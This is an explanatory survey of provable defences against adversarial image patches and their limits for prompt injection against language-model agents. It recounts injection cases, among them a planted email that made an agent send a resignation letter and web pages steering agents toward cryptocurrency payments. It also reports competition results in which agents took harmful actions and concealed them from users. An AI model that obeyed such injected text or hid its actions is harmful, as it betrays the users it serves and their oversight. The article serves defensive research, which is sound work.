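# Provable guarantees against localized input corruption and their limits for prompt injection

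## What does a provable guarantee against a corrupted region promise?

An attacker who controls only a small part of a machine-learning system's input can sometimes decide its output. In image recognition, that part is a patch of pixels, and researchers have built defences against such patches that come with mathematical proofs. For language models that read web pages, emails and files on behalf of their users, it is a passage of hostile text. Most defences against hostile text have test results but no proof. Judging whether the image proofs carry over to text requires knowing exactly what they establish.

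### Two attacks on part of an input

An *adversarial patch* is a bounded region of an image in which the attacker can set every pixel to any value. Most earlier attacks on image classifiers changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced part of the image. They searched for the patch that most raised the probability of a chosen label, averaged over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, and printed it as a sticker. A standard classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, so one person can design a patch for others to print and use.

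*Indirect prompt injection* is hostile text placed in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. The hostile text may arrive in any retrieved document or tool result. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software fetches documents that look relevant to a query and gives them to the model with the query. An *agent* can also act by calling tools, such as a search or a shell command. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model receives instructions from the developer and the user, may retrieve documents, may reason about a plan, and then calls a tool. The surrounding software executes the call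 and adds the result to the model's context, the running text from which the model works, and the loop starts again.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

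The analogy suggests itself because both attackers have full control over a small part of the input and none over the rest. The person who prints the sticker can't repaint the banana, just as the sender of a malicious email can't edit the user's request or the other messages in the inbox. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of threat model, with an attacker who controls a fixed portion of a single external source. The patch then corresponds to an *injected span*, a contiguous run of attacker-written text inside a longer document. The explanations of why the attacks work are also similar. Brown and colleagues attribute the patch's success to its being far more salient to the classifier than any real object in the scene, while Wang and colleagues describe injected text as drawing the model's attention away from its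 legitimate instructions.

### The certificate

Take a clean input $x$ whose right answer is $y$, and call the defended system $D$. The *corruption budget* is the most that the defender supposes the attacker to control: a patch size, a number of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or a number of documents. The budget fixes a set $A(x)$, which contains every corrupted version of $x$ that the attacker could produce. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write this set out for patches. Let $r$ be a grid of zeros and ones, with zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere, and let $R$ be the collection of all allowed patch positions. Then

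$$A(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1-r) \odot z \;:\; r \in R,\ z \text{ any image} \,\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the original image survives untouched, and inside it anything goes. A *certificate* for $x$ is a proof that

$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

Unlike testing, the guarantee covers every possible corruption of the region. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224 image has about a thousand pixels with three colour values each, and the number of ways to fill it, in one position alone, has more than 7,000 digits. Nobody can try them all, so the proof has to cover them without checking each one. It also holds against an attacker who knows the defence and has a full copy of the model, and Xiang and colleagues point out that the defender therefore doesn't have to predict how such an attacker would proceed.

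Two figures summarise how a defence performs on a set of test inputs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unattacked inputs that the defended system gets right, and *certified accuracy* is the share that it gets right and that also carry a certificate. PatchCleanser, which masks each image twice, reached 83.8% clean and 60.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, against a single square patch covering 2% of the pixels. So no such patch, wherever the attacker puts it, could bring accuracy on those photographs below 60.4%. The defence also labels another 23.4% of the photographs correctly when they are unattacked, but some patch might defeat it on those. The certificate does not cover a larger patch, such as one of 3%, or a second patch elsewhere in the picture.

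Unlike a provable guarantee, an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, covers only the attacks that somebody thought of trying. A defence with a rate of zero can still be broken by a new attack, especially from an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Xiang and colleagues mention two early patch defences that adaptive attacks broke, and Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks have since broken prompt-injection defences with reported success rates of zero. Testing more attacks helps only a little. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the many successful attacks found by a red team (people or programs assigned to attack a system) may all be repeats of one attack, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

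### Recovery and detection

The definition above is one of *certified recovery*: the system still gives the right output under attack. *Certified detection* is weaker. The system either gives the right output or raises an alarm. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, put the two side by side. Write $g$ for the label that the system returns and $v$ for its alarm. Recovery requires $g(x') = g(x)$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$. Detection requires only that, for every $x'$ in $A(x)$,

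$$g(x') \neq g(x) \;\Rightarrow\; v(x') = \text{True}.$$

Both conditions compare the attacked output with the clean one, so the clean output has to be right for either to be worth having.

In some cases, detection is the strongest guarantee possible. *PatchCensor* (2021) gives the clearest example, in which the patch may cover the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. No processing can recover the lost pixels, but a detector only has to find an inconsistency.

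Under the weaker guarantee, an attacker who cannot force a wrong answer can still force an alarm every time. Xiang and colleagues object that a self-driving car without a human driver has nobody to hand the decision to. The same objection applies to an email agent that stops working when an alarm is raised, because anyone who can send it a message can then halt its work. A system that raises an alarm on every input also satisfies the formal condition, so a detection guarantee means little unless we know how often the system raises an alarm on clean inputs.

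### Deleting and hiding parts of the input

In each of the relevant proofs, the defender runs the model on many altered copies of the input, made so that the attacker's region cannot affect all of them.

With *ablation*, each copy keeps only a small part of the image, such as a narrow strip, and the model votes for a label based on that part alone. A patch of known size can overlap only a limited number of strips, which can be calculated from the sizes of the patch and the strips. If the winning label has a large enough lead, changing that many votes cannot change the result.

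*Masking* does the reverse, hiding a small part of the image in each copy and keeping the rest. The defender uses a *covering mask set*, in which at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is, so at least one copy contains no attacker pixels. The defender does not know which copy that is, and most of the design work in masking defences goes into identifying it.

The most similar approach for retrieved documents is *isolate and aggregate*, which the RobustRAG defence uses. The model answers from each document separately, and a fixed rule combines the answers so that no single document has much influence on the result.

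Defenders usually compute these certificates in advance, on clean images whose labels they know, but a deployed system receives images that may already carry a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a system can certify such images as they arrive. Existing masking defences cannot do so when the patch has changed the underlying model's label. They certify an image only if the model gives the same label to it and to all its masked copies, but here the unmasked image gets the attacker's label and the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the original one. The defence may still return the right label for the patched image, as its theorem guarantees, but it cannot certify that label. MRCert uses additional masks to solve this problem. Assuming that every incoming image is either clean or a patched version of a clean one, it reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on patched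 ImageNet pictures with a 16-pixel patch, where the strongest earlier method certifies none.

### What the proof takes for granted

Every certificate has premises, and for language models it matters a great deal whether the attacker can influence them. PatchCleanser's theorem requires that the model label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks from the set. The defender can check this without running any attack. If the condition holds, it holds for every patch within the budget, because it depends only on the clean image, which the attacker does not control. The budget is also a premise and can be wrong, but it limits only how much of the image the attacker can change, not what he puts there.

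An *attack-side assumption* is a premise about how the model behaves on material the attacker wrote. The certificate in Robey and colleagues' *SmoothLLM* (2023) depends on one. SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts with which a user tries to make a model break its own rules. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters some of the characters in each, and follows the majority outcome. The certificate gives the probability that the majority resists the attack, assuming that the hostile part of the prompt is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever $k$ or more of its characters change. The voting arithmetic is sound, but no test on clean prompts can establish $k$-instability, because the attacker chooses the hostile text.

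Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked the assumption against real attacks on two models with seven billion parameters each. The success rate fell gradually rather than dropping to zero at some threshold. In one setting, their fitted curve is still near 10% after ten changed characters and levels off at about 4%. They propose a softer premise, under which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the altered attacks may still succeed, and estimate $\varepsilon$ from data. The resulting number is more believable, but the premise is still an assumption about attacks. The estimate comes from attacks already collected, and their threat model leaves out an attacker who adapts to the random changes. Such an attacker might rely on meaning, since in their results attacks that work through meaning held up better against altered characters than attacks built from strings of odd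 symbols.

### Measured attack rates in 2026

The case for a proof rests on measured attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models acting as tool-using, coding and computer-use agents. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply to the user. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

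These rates include every trial message in the denominator, but participants submitted only 67,634 of them for judging. Counting only submissions raises the overall success rate from 3% to about 13%. Participants also saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to provoke. Few real attackers would have this information, so the organisers call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Participants' effort also varied across models and scenarios.

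Two findings seem more informative than the success rates. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an agent that processes thousands of outside messages a day. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of its 37 scored scenarios, and at least one did in each of the other 13, so attempts are not independent. If they were, about 140 attempts at a 0.5% success rate would give an attacker even odds of at least one success.

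*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. Its benchmark gives an agent one of 40 long tasks in an isolated computer environment, such as fixing a build or deploying a service, and plants one of 56 prepared attacks in files or outputs the agent will encounter. Across 19 models and 26,220 undefended runs, a language model acting as judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of cases on average, and automatic checks found concrete damage in 15.4%. The models' rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% by the judge's count. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from runs that a spending limit cut short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness; the next lowest is 8.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the competition's, which counted people's failed experiments and usually required concealment.

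INFUSE tested defences on a subset of tasks chosen because agents did badly on them. Explicit warnings in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while two off-the-shelf safety classifiers left it at about 44%. The reduction from warnings is large and worth having, but it was measured against a fixed list of 20 attacks written without knowledge of the warnings. It therefore doesn't establish how well the warnings would work against attacks designed to get around them. The software around the model also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, only 22.4% worked again.

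Attackers have also started using prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Security practitioners are not optimistic about proofs against prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees "challenging", and that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, explained why in the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers eventually learned to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which data passes for a database command, because databases can keep commands and data separate by construction. A language model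 only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces that separation. David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

His argument is hard to dispute for a model that takes in trusted and hostile text together. But with ablation, masking and isolation, some of the runs contain no hostile text, and in those runs it does not matter that the model cannot tell data from instructions.

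## How does voting over small pieces of an image yield a guarantee?

The first certified defence against patches, introduced in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020), did not use voting. Before presenting it, the paper breaks two published defences that had reported good results. One of them smoothed away sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. An ImageNet classifier that used it kept 78% accuracy under a patch 42 pixels square, but accuracy fell to 14% once the attack took the smoothing into account.

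### Bounding every unit of the network

Their method, *interval bound propagation*, tracks the range of values that each unit of a neural network can take. Suppose that the patch's position is fixed. Each pixel inside the patch may have any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside has a single known value. If a unit in the first layer computes $2a - 3b$, where $a = 0.5$ lies outside the patch and $b$ lies inside it, the unit's output must be between −2 and 1. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$, inputs with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$ give outputs in the range

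$$W\mu + c \;\pm\; |W|\,r.$$

The usual activation function replaces negative numbers with zero at both ends of each range, so −2 to 1 becomes 0 to 1. Repeating this process layer by layer produces a range for the final score of every class. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for any other, no patch in that position can change the answer. The defender then repeats the calculation for every other position.

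These ranges are valid but too wide, because the arithmetic ignores how the units' outputs depend on each other. If one unit outputs $b$, which lies between 0 and 1, and another outputs $1-b$, their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2. The excess width grows with depth, so Chiang and colleagues had to train networks specifically to keep the ranges narrow.

That training requires a lot of computation. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes, a patch 5 pixels square has 784 possible positions, and each needs its own pass through the network at every training step. A patch 32 pixels square in a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture has 37,249 possible positions. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers on every position would take almost 15 days, so they trained it on a sample of positions and checked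 all of them only at the end. The network reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy against 5-pixel patches, whereas the same architecture without a defence gets about 89% of clean images right. They wrote that the method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

### Counting votes from vertical bands

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapts an existing defence against attacks on scattered pixels, without analysing the inside of the network. The existing defence classifies an image many times, each time keeping a few randomly chosen pixels and blanking out the rest. Because a patch is a single block, Levine and Feizi kept a single block of pixels instead. In an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include an attacked one 46% of the time, but a 2-by-2 block overlaps the patch only 25% of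 the time.

Using connected pieces also removes the need for random sampling. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from the 784 in an image of a handwritten digit, so the older defence could only estimate the vote counts. An image $w$ pixels wide has only $w$ vertical bands of a given width, so the defender can classify every one. On CIFAR-10 that means 32 passes through the network instead of at least 10,000, and counting the votes exactly raised certified accuracy by about seven percentage points.

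For each starting column, *derandomized smoothing* keeps a band of $s$ columns, wrapping round to the left edge where needed, and replaces all other pixels with a special blank value. A base classifier trained on images blanked out in this way votes, for each band, for every class whose score passes a threshold, so it may abstain or vote for several classes. The number of bands of image $x$ that yield a vote for class $c$ is written $n_c(x)$. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class with the lower index.

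Now let an attacker place a patch $m$ pixels wide in columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band that starts at column $j$ covers columns $j$ to $j+s-1$. The two overlap exactly when

$$i - s + 1 \;\le\; j \;\le\; i + m - 1,$$

and $m+s-1$ values of $j$ satisfy this. Call that number $\Delta$. Every other band contains only pixels that the attacker cannot change, so the classifier receives the same input as before and votes the same way. No class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ votes. At worst, all the touched bands switch from the winner $c$ to a single rival $c'$, which costs the winner $\Delta$ votes and gives the rival $\Delta$. The lead then shrinks by $2\Delta$, so the answer cannot change if

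$$n_c(x) \;>\; n_{c'}(x) + 2(m+s-1) \quad \text{for every } c' \neq c.$$

A lead of exactly $2\Delta$ votes can shrink to a tie at worst. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the lower label number, so this lead is enough if the winner's number is lower than the rival's, but one vote short if it is higher. Later papers usually ignore this refinement and require a lead of more than $2\Delta$.

If an ImageNet picture is 224 pixels wide, the patch is 32 pixels square (2% of the pixels) and each band is 19 pixels wide, the patch can touch $32 + 19 - 1 = 50$ bands. Each vote the attacker changes can cut the winner's lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 guarantees the result. Suppose each band casts one vote and only two classes receive any. With 165 votes to 59, the lead is 106 and the picture is certified, because changing 50 votes would still leave the winner ahead by 115 to 109. With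 160 to 64, the lead is 96 and the same attack could reverse the result to 110 to 114. With 162 to 62, the lead is exactly 100 and the attack could produce a tie at 112, which is broken by the labels' numbering.

The proof counts every vote from a band containing attacker pixels as lost, so it holds however the classifier behaves on those bands and whatever pixels the attacker chooses. This is pessimistic, so an image without a certificate may still be safe against every real patch.

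On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5×5-pixel patches. Their certified accuracy was nearly double that of interval bounds, and training took about a sixth of the time. On ImageNet, they certified only 13.9% of images.

### Where the patch lands

The $2\Delta$ rule assumes that every touched band was a vote for the winner. Often some were already votes for the rival, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, therefore check each patch position separately. For each one, they set aside the votes that the patch can touch and check whether the winner's lead among the rest is larger than the number set aside. In their example, the winner leads by 5 overall and the patch can touch three votes. The simple rule requires a lead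 above 6, so it gives no certificate. But the winner leads by only 1 among those three votes, so its lead among the others is 4, which is more than 3, and this position passes the check.

The picture with 160 votes to 64 could get a certificate in the same way. At every position of the patch, at least three of the touched bands would have to vote for the rival. This is likely if the rival's 64 votes are spread across the picture, but impossible if they all come from one side. In Metzen and Yatsura's experiments, the finer check typically raised the same model's certified accuracy by about three percentage points and took almost no extra time.

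They also pointed out that vertical bands are weak against wide, short patches. A patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high has about as many pixels as a 5-by-5 square, but with 4-pixel bands on a 32-pixel image it can touch 27 of the 32 bands. If each band casts one vote, no lead is large enough to guarantee the result. Certified accuracy fell almost to zero against such patches. Using square blocks instead of bands would remove the weakness, but a 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 blocks to classify. An attack budget such as "2% of the pixels" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the patch's shape.

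### The same count inside one network

Classifying hundreds of bands separately is slow. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gets a similar set of local predictions from a single pass. A convolutional network computes a grid of features, each of which depends on one square region of the image, its *receptive field*. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, larger than the image, so a patch can influence most of the features. In the paper's tests, a patch covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet pictures.

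BagNet, a variant with smaller filters, can have receptive fields only 17 pixels wide. If the fields are $r$ pixels wide and $t$ pixels apart, a patch $m$ pixels wide can reach at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{m + r - 1}{t} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction, which is the formula for bands with a spacing added. BagNet's fields are eight pixels apart, so a 32-pixel patch can reach a 6-by-6 block, or 36 of the 676 features.

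Limiting the number of corrupted features isn't enough, because an ordinary network adds up every feature's score, and one corrupted score could be large enough to outweigh the rest. Clipped BagNet, another defence from 2020, limits each score to the range from −1 to 1, so $k$ corrupted features can shift the gap between two classes by at most $2k$. Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert converts each score to 0 or 1, which makes the classification a vote again. It certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for derandomized smoothing with square blocks.

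PatchGuard uses *robust masking*. For each class, the defence sets negative values in the map of evidence to zero, then slides a window across the map to find the position with the most evidence. The window is as large as the largest block that a patch could corrupt. The defence deletes the evidence inside the window at that position and adds up the rest. It then returns the class with the highest total.

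The proof compares the most evidence a wrong class can have after the defence with the least the right class can have. For any wrong class, let $t$ be its evidence outside the attacker's block and $e$ its evidence inside. The defence deletes the window with the largest total, which is at least $e$ because the attacker's block is one of the candidates. At most $t + e - e = t$ remains, so the class ends up with no more evidence than it already had outside the block. For the right class, the attacker's best move is to erase all evidence inside his block, after which the defence deletes the strongest remaining window. If the remainder still exceeds $t$ for every wrong class, and this holds for every position of the block, the image is certified.

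With robust masking, BagNet reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. BagNet alone scores 56.5% on clean images, so deleting legitimate evidence from them did little harm. The whole defence took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 388 for derandomized smoothing. The defender has to choose the window size beforehand, but overestimating the patch size lowers certified accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a window meant for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size.

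Voting can also support a weaker guarantee, that the right label stays among the top few. This may be enough for a shopping app that shows several candidates for a photographed product. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, found that earlier certificates of this kind counted the attacker's votes more than once. In their example, "panda" has nine votes, "cat" and "dog" have four each, and a patch can change three of panda's votes. Panda would then have six and either rival could reach seven, so comparing panda with one rival at a time suggests that it might fall to third place. But lifting both rivals even to six would take four votes and the attacker has only three, so panda stays in the top two. Their defence, CostCert, calculates the fewest votes needed to push the right label off the list and compares that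 with the number the attacker can change. Against patches 96 pixels square, it kept up to 57.3% certified accuracy, while PatchGuard had none.

### Why transformers improved the votes

Under this vote count, the only way to certify more images for a given patch size and band width is to use a base classifier that is right about more of the bands. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a token that also records its position. In every layer, each token can draw on information from all the others.

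A transformer suits a picture that is more than nine-tenths blank because its first layer can relate the top of a visible band to the bottom. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so it needs many layers to relate distant ones and has to process the blank areas too. With a transformer, the defender can also drop tokens that contain only blank pixels, because the remaining tokens still carry their positions. This saves most of the computation and barely affects accuracy.

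On ImageNet, with 19-pixel bands and patches covering 2% of the image, a ResNet-50 base classifier reached 51.5% clean accuracy and 18.3% certified accuracy, while a transformer of similar size reached 63.5% and 31.6%. The transformer architecture helps, but part of that gap comes from the band width. When Salman and colleagues retrained the ResNet on 37-pixel bands, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, still below the transformer's.

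In *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model, ECViT, to reconstruct missing parts of a picture in three stages of increasing difficulty: the whole picture from 60% of it, then a 60% region from 30%, and finally a 30% region from a single thin band. They also restricted attention to tokens within the same band, which lets one pass handle several bands. ECViT reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is about ten points above the 31.9% they report for a plain transformer, but Salman and colleagues got 38.2% from the same architecture and band width, so the new training probably adds closer to three or four points.

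The table gives ImageNet results against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, as Salman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report them. The ECViT time comes from a separate measurement that includes data preparation, so it is only roughly comparable to the other times.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |
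| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 3.05 |
| Derandomized smoothing, original | 44.4% | 14.0% | 149.5 |
| BagCert | 46.0% | 23.0% | not given |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.05 |
| Smoothed transformer, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| Smoothed transformer, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| ECViT, 37-pixel bands | 78.6% | 41.7% | 40.5 |

These figures date from 2020 to 2022, and masking defences have since overtaken them; PatchCleanser's 60.4% is already well above them. Certified accuracy tripled in those two years with almost the same proof, which shows how much of the early loss of accuracy came from weak base classifiers.

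### The price of ablation

Each vote uses one 19-pixel band, which is 8.5% of a 224-pixel-wide picture. The defence discards the rest before that vote, even when the picture is clean. The largest transformer that Salman and colleagues tested classifies 81.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly from the whole picture and 69.3% by voting over 19-pixel bands.

Wider bands show the classifier more of the image, but each patch then touches more bands. Widening them from 19 to 37 pixels raises the number of touched bands from 50 to 68 and the required lead from 100 to 136 votes. On ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and hardly changed certified accuracy, because the two effects roughly cancel. On MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, widening the bands from 2 to 9 pixels raised Levine and Feizi's clean accuracy from 96.8% to 98.8% but lowered certified accuracy against a 5-pixel patch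 from 53.2% to 8.2%.

MNIST digits cause another difficulty because many bands of a digit image are entirely black and contain no evidence for any class. A classifier that can't abstain has to guess on those bands, and Levine and Feizi's best certified accuracy without abstention was 22.2%. MNIST is also the only benchmark on which interval bounds beat their method, by 60.4% to 52.4%.

How much a fragment reveals depends on the classification task as well as the picture. Against 2% patches, PatchGuard certifies 86.7% of pictures on a task with ten classes and 26.0% on one with a thousand. A small piece of a picture may be enough to distinguish a fish from a church but not one breed of terrier from another. Better training can help a classifier use fragments, as the transformers showed, but it cannot add information that a fragment lacks. For example, no narrow band from the middle of a picture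 shows whether the left edge matches the right edge, so voting over such bands doesn't reveal it either.

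## How does masking an image twice recover the right label?

When voting over narrow bands, each vote uses less than a tenth of the picture. Masking blanks out only one square at a time, so a copy with the patch masked still shows most of the picture. The defence changes only the image, so it works with any classifier.

### Why one round is not enough

PatchCleanser, the double-masking defence of Xiang and colleagues, makes 36 copies of an image in its standard setting, each with a different mask. For almost every position of a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, exactly one mask hides the patch completely. The other 35 copies still show some of the attacker's pixels, and the defender doesn't know which copy is clean.

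A majority vote fails because the attacker may control 35 of the 36 votes. Trusting the one vote that differs is better. If 35 masked copies of a dog picture are labeled "cat" and one is labeled "dog", the "dog" label probably comes from the copy whose mask removed the patch. But an attacker who knows this rule can look for a patch that produces a third label when a mask hides part of it. The defender might then get 34 votes for "cat", one for "dog" and one for "fox", with no way to choose between the last two.

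### The second round

PatchCleanser tests each dissenting copy by adding a second mask. If the first mask has already removed the patch, the copy is a clean picture with a square missing, and losing another square should rarely change its label. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the label should change. The procedure has three possible exits:

1. Classify all 36 one-mask copies. If they all get the same label, return it.
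2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each copy with a different label, keep its mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the resulting two-mask copies get the same label, return that label.
3. If no dissenting copy passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

In the example, the "dog" copy keeps its label under every second mask, so the defence returns "dog". The "fox" copy fails because at least one second mask hides the patch and turns its label back to "dog". Clean pictures usually exit at step 1, after 36 runs of the model. Step 3 is mainly for clean pictures in which a mask hides something important and a few copies get a wrong label.

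### The proof

Let $F$ be the model and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of masks, each a grid with zeros inside its square and ones elsewhere. Because $\mathcal{M}$ is a covering mask set, some mask $M^*$ in it is zero on every pixel of the patch, whatever the patch's position. Let $x'$ be a patched version of the clean image $x$. Since the two differ only inside the patch,

$$x' \odot M^* = x \odot M^*.$$

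The theorem's other condition, that the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, is called *two-mask correctness*:

$$F(x \odot M_1 \odot M_2) = y \quad \text{for all } M_1, M_2 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ may be the same mask, so the condition includes all the one-mask copies. If the condition holds, PatchCleanser returns $y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$. The proof goes through the exits in turn.

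Suppose the defence stops at step 1 because the copies agree on a label. One of those copies is $x' \odot M^*$, which is identical to $x \odot M^*$, and the model labels $x \odot M^*$ as $y$. The shared label is therefore $y$.

Suppose it stops at step 2, because all the two-mask copies made from some first mask $M_1$ have the same label. One of the second masks is $M^*$, and $x' \odot M_1 \odot M^*$ is identical to $x \odot M_1 \odot M^*$, which the model labels $y$, so the shared label is again $y$.

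Suppose the defence reaches step 3 and the most common label is wrong. The copy under $M^*$ has the label $y$, which differs from the most common label, so step 2 tested it. Every two-mask copy made from it is identical to a two-mask copy of the clean image, and the model labels all of those $y$. The copy would therefore have passed the test and the defence would have stopped at step 2, which is a contradiction. So if the defence reaches step 3, the most common label is $y$.

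The theorem needs no assumption about the attack because the argument doesn't depend on how the model labels copies in which attacker pixels remain visible. One clean copy is enough to recover the right label even if the attacker chooses the labels of the other 35.

For any one patch position, the proof uses only the mask pairs that include $M^*$. A picture that fails the full check can therefore still have a guarantee against patches in some positions. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels, and it records the result for each mask separately to make use of these partial guarantees.

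### Choosing the masks

Placing a patch-sized mask at each of the 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel patch would leave almost 700 million pairs to check. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each axis, the distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

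The extra $s-1$ pixels of width ensure that at least one mask covers the whole patch. A patch can start at most $s-1$ pixels after the start of the nearest mask to its left, so a mask of width $p+s-1$ still reaches the patch's far edge.

With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the distance is $\lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ and the width is $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. Doing the same for the rows gives 36 masks. There are 630 ways to choose two different masks and 36 ways to use one mask twice, so the certificate requires 666 correct predictions.

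Each of these masks hides about 8% of the picture, and two hide at most 16%. With three masks per axis instead of six, each mask widens to 96 pixels and two can hide 37%. Using fewer, wider masks makes the defence faster but the pictures harder to recognise. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per picture. A faster one took 79 milliseconds and lost little clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

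### Results on ImageNet

The PatchCleanser figures given earlier come from its first preprint. In the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. The defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, since the same vision transformer scores 84.8% without it. ECViT, the strongest of the band-voting defences described above, reached 41.7% certified accuracy.

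Most of the remaining loss occurs because one wrong answer among the 666 is enough to lose the certificate. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on pictures with two randomly placed squares blanked out. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained instead on the masks on which the model performed worst. Finding the worst pair exactly takes 666 runs for each training picture. Their method takes 26 runs by looking for the worst single mask and then the worst second mask to add to it, trying large masks before the smaller ones inside them.

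In tests on a vision transformer, certified accuracy rose from 61.2% to 63.1% against 2% patches, and from 58.1% to 62.3% against 3% patches. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. Training on random pairs from the defence's own mask set did not produce similar gains, so the improvement seems to come from choosing difficult masks.

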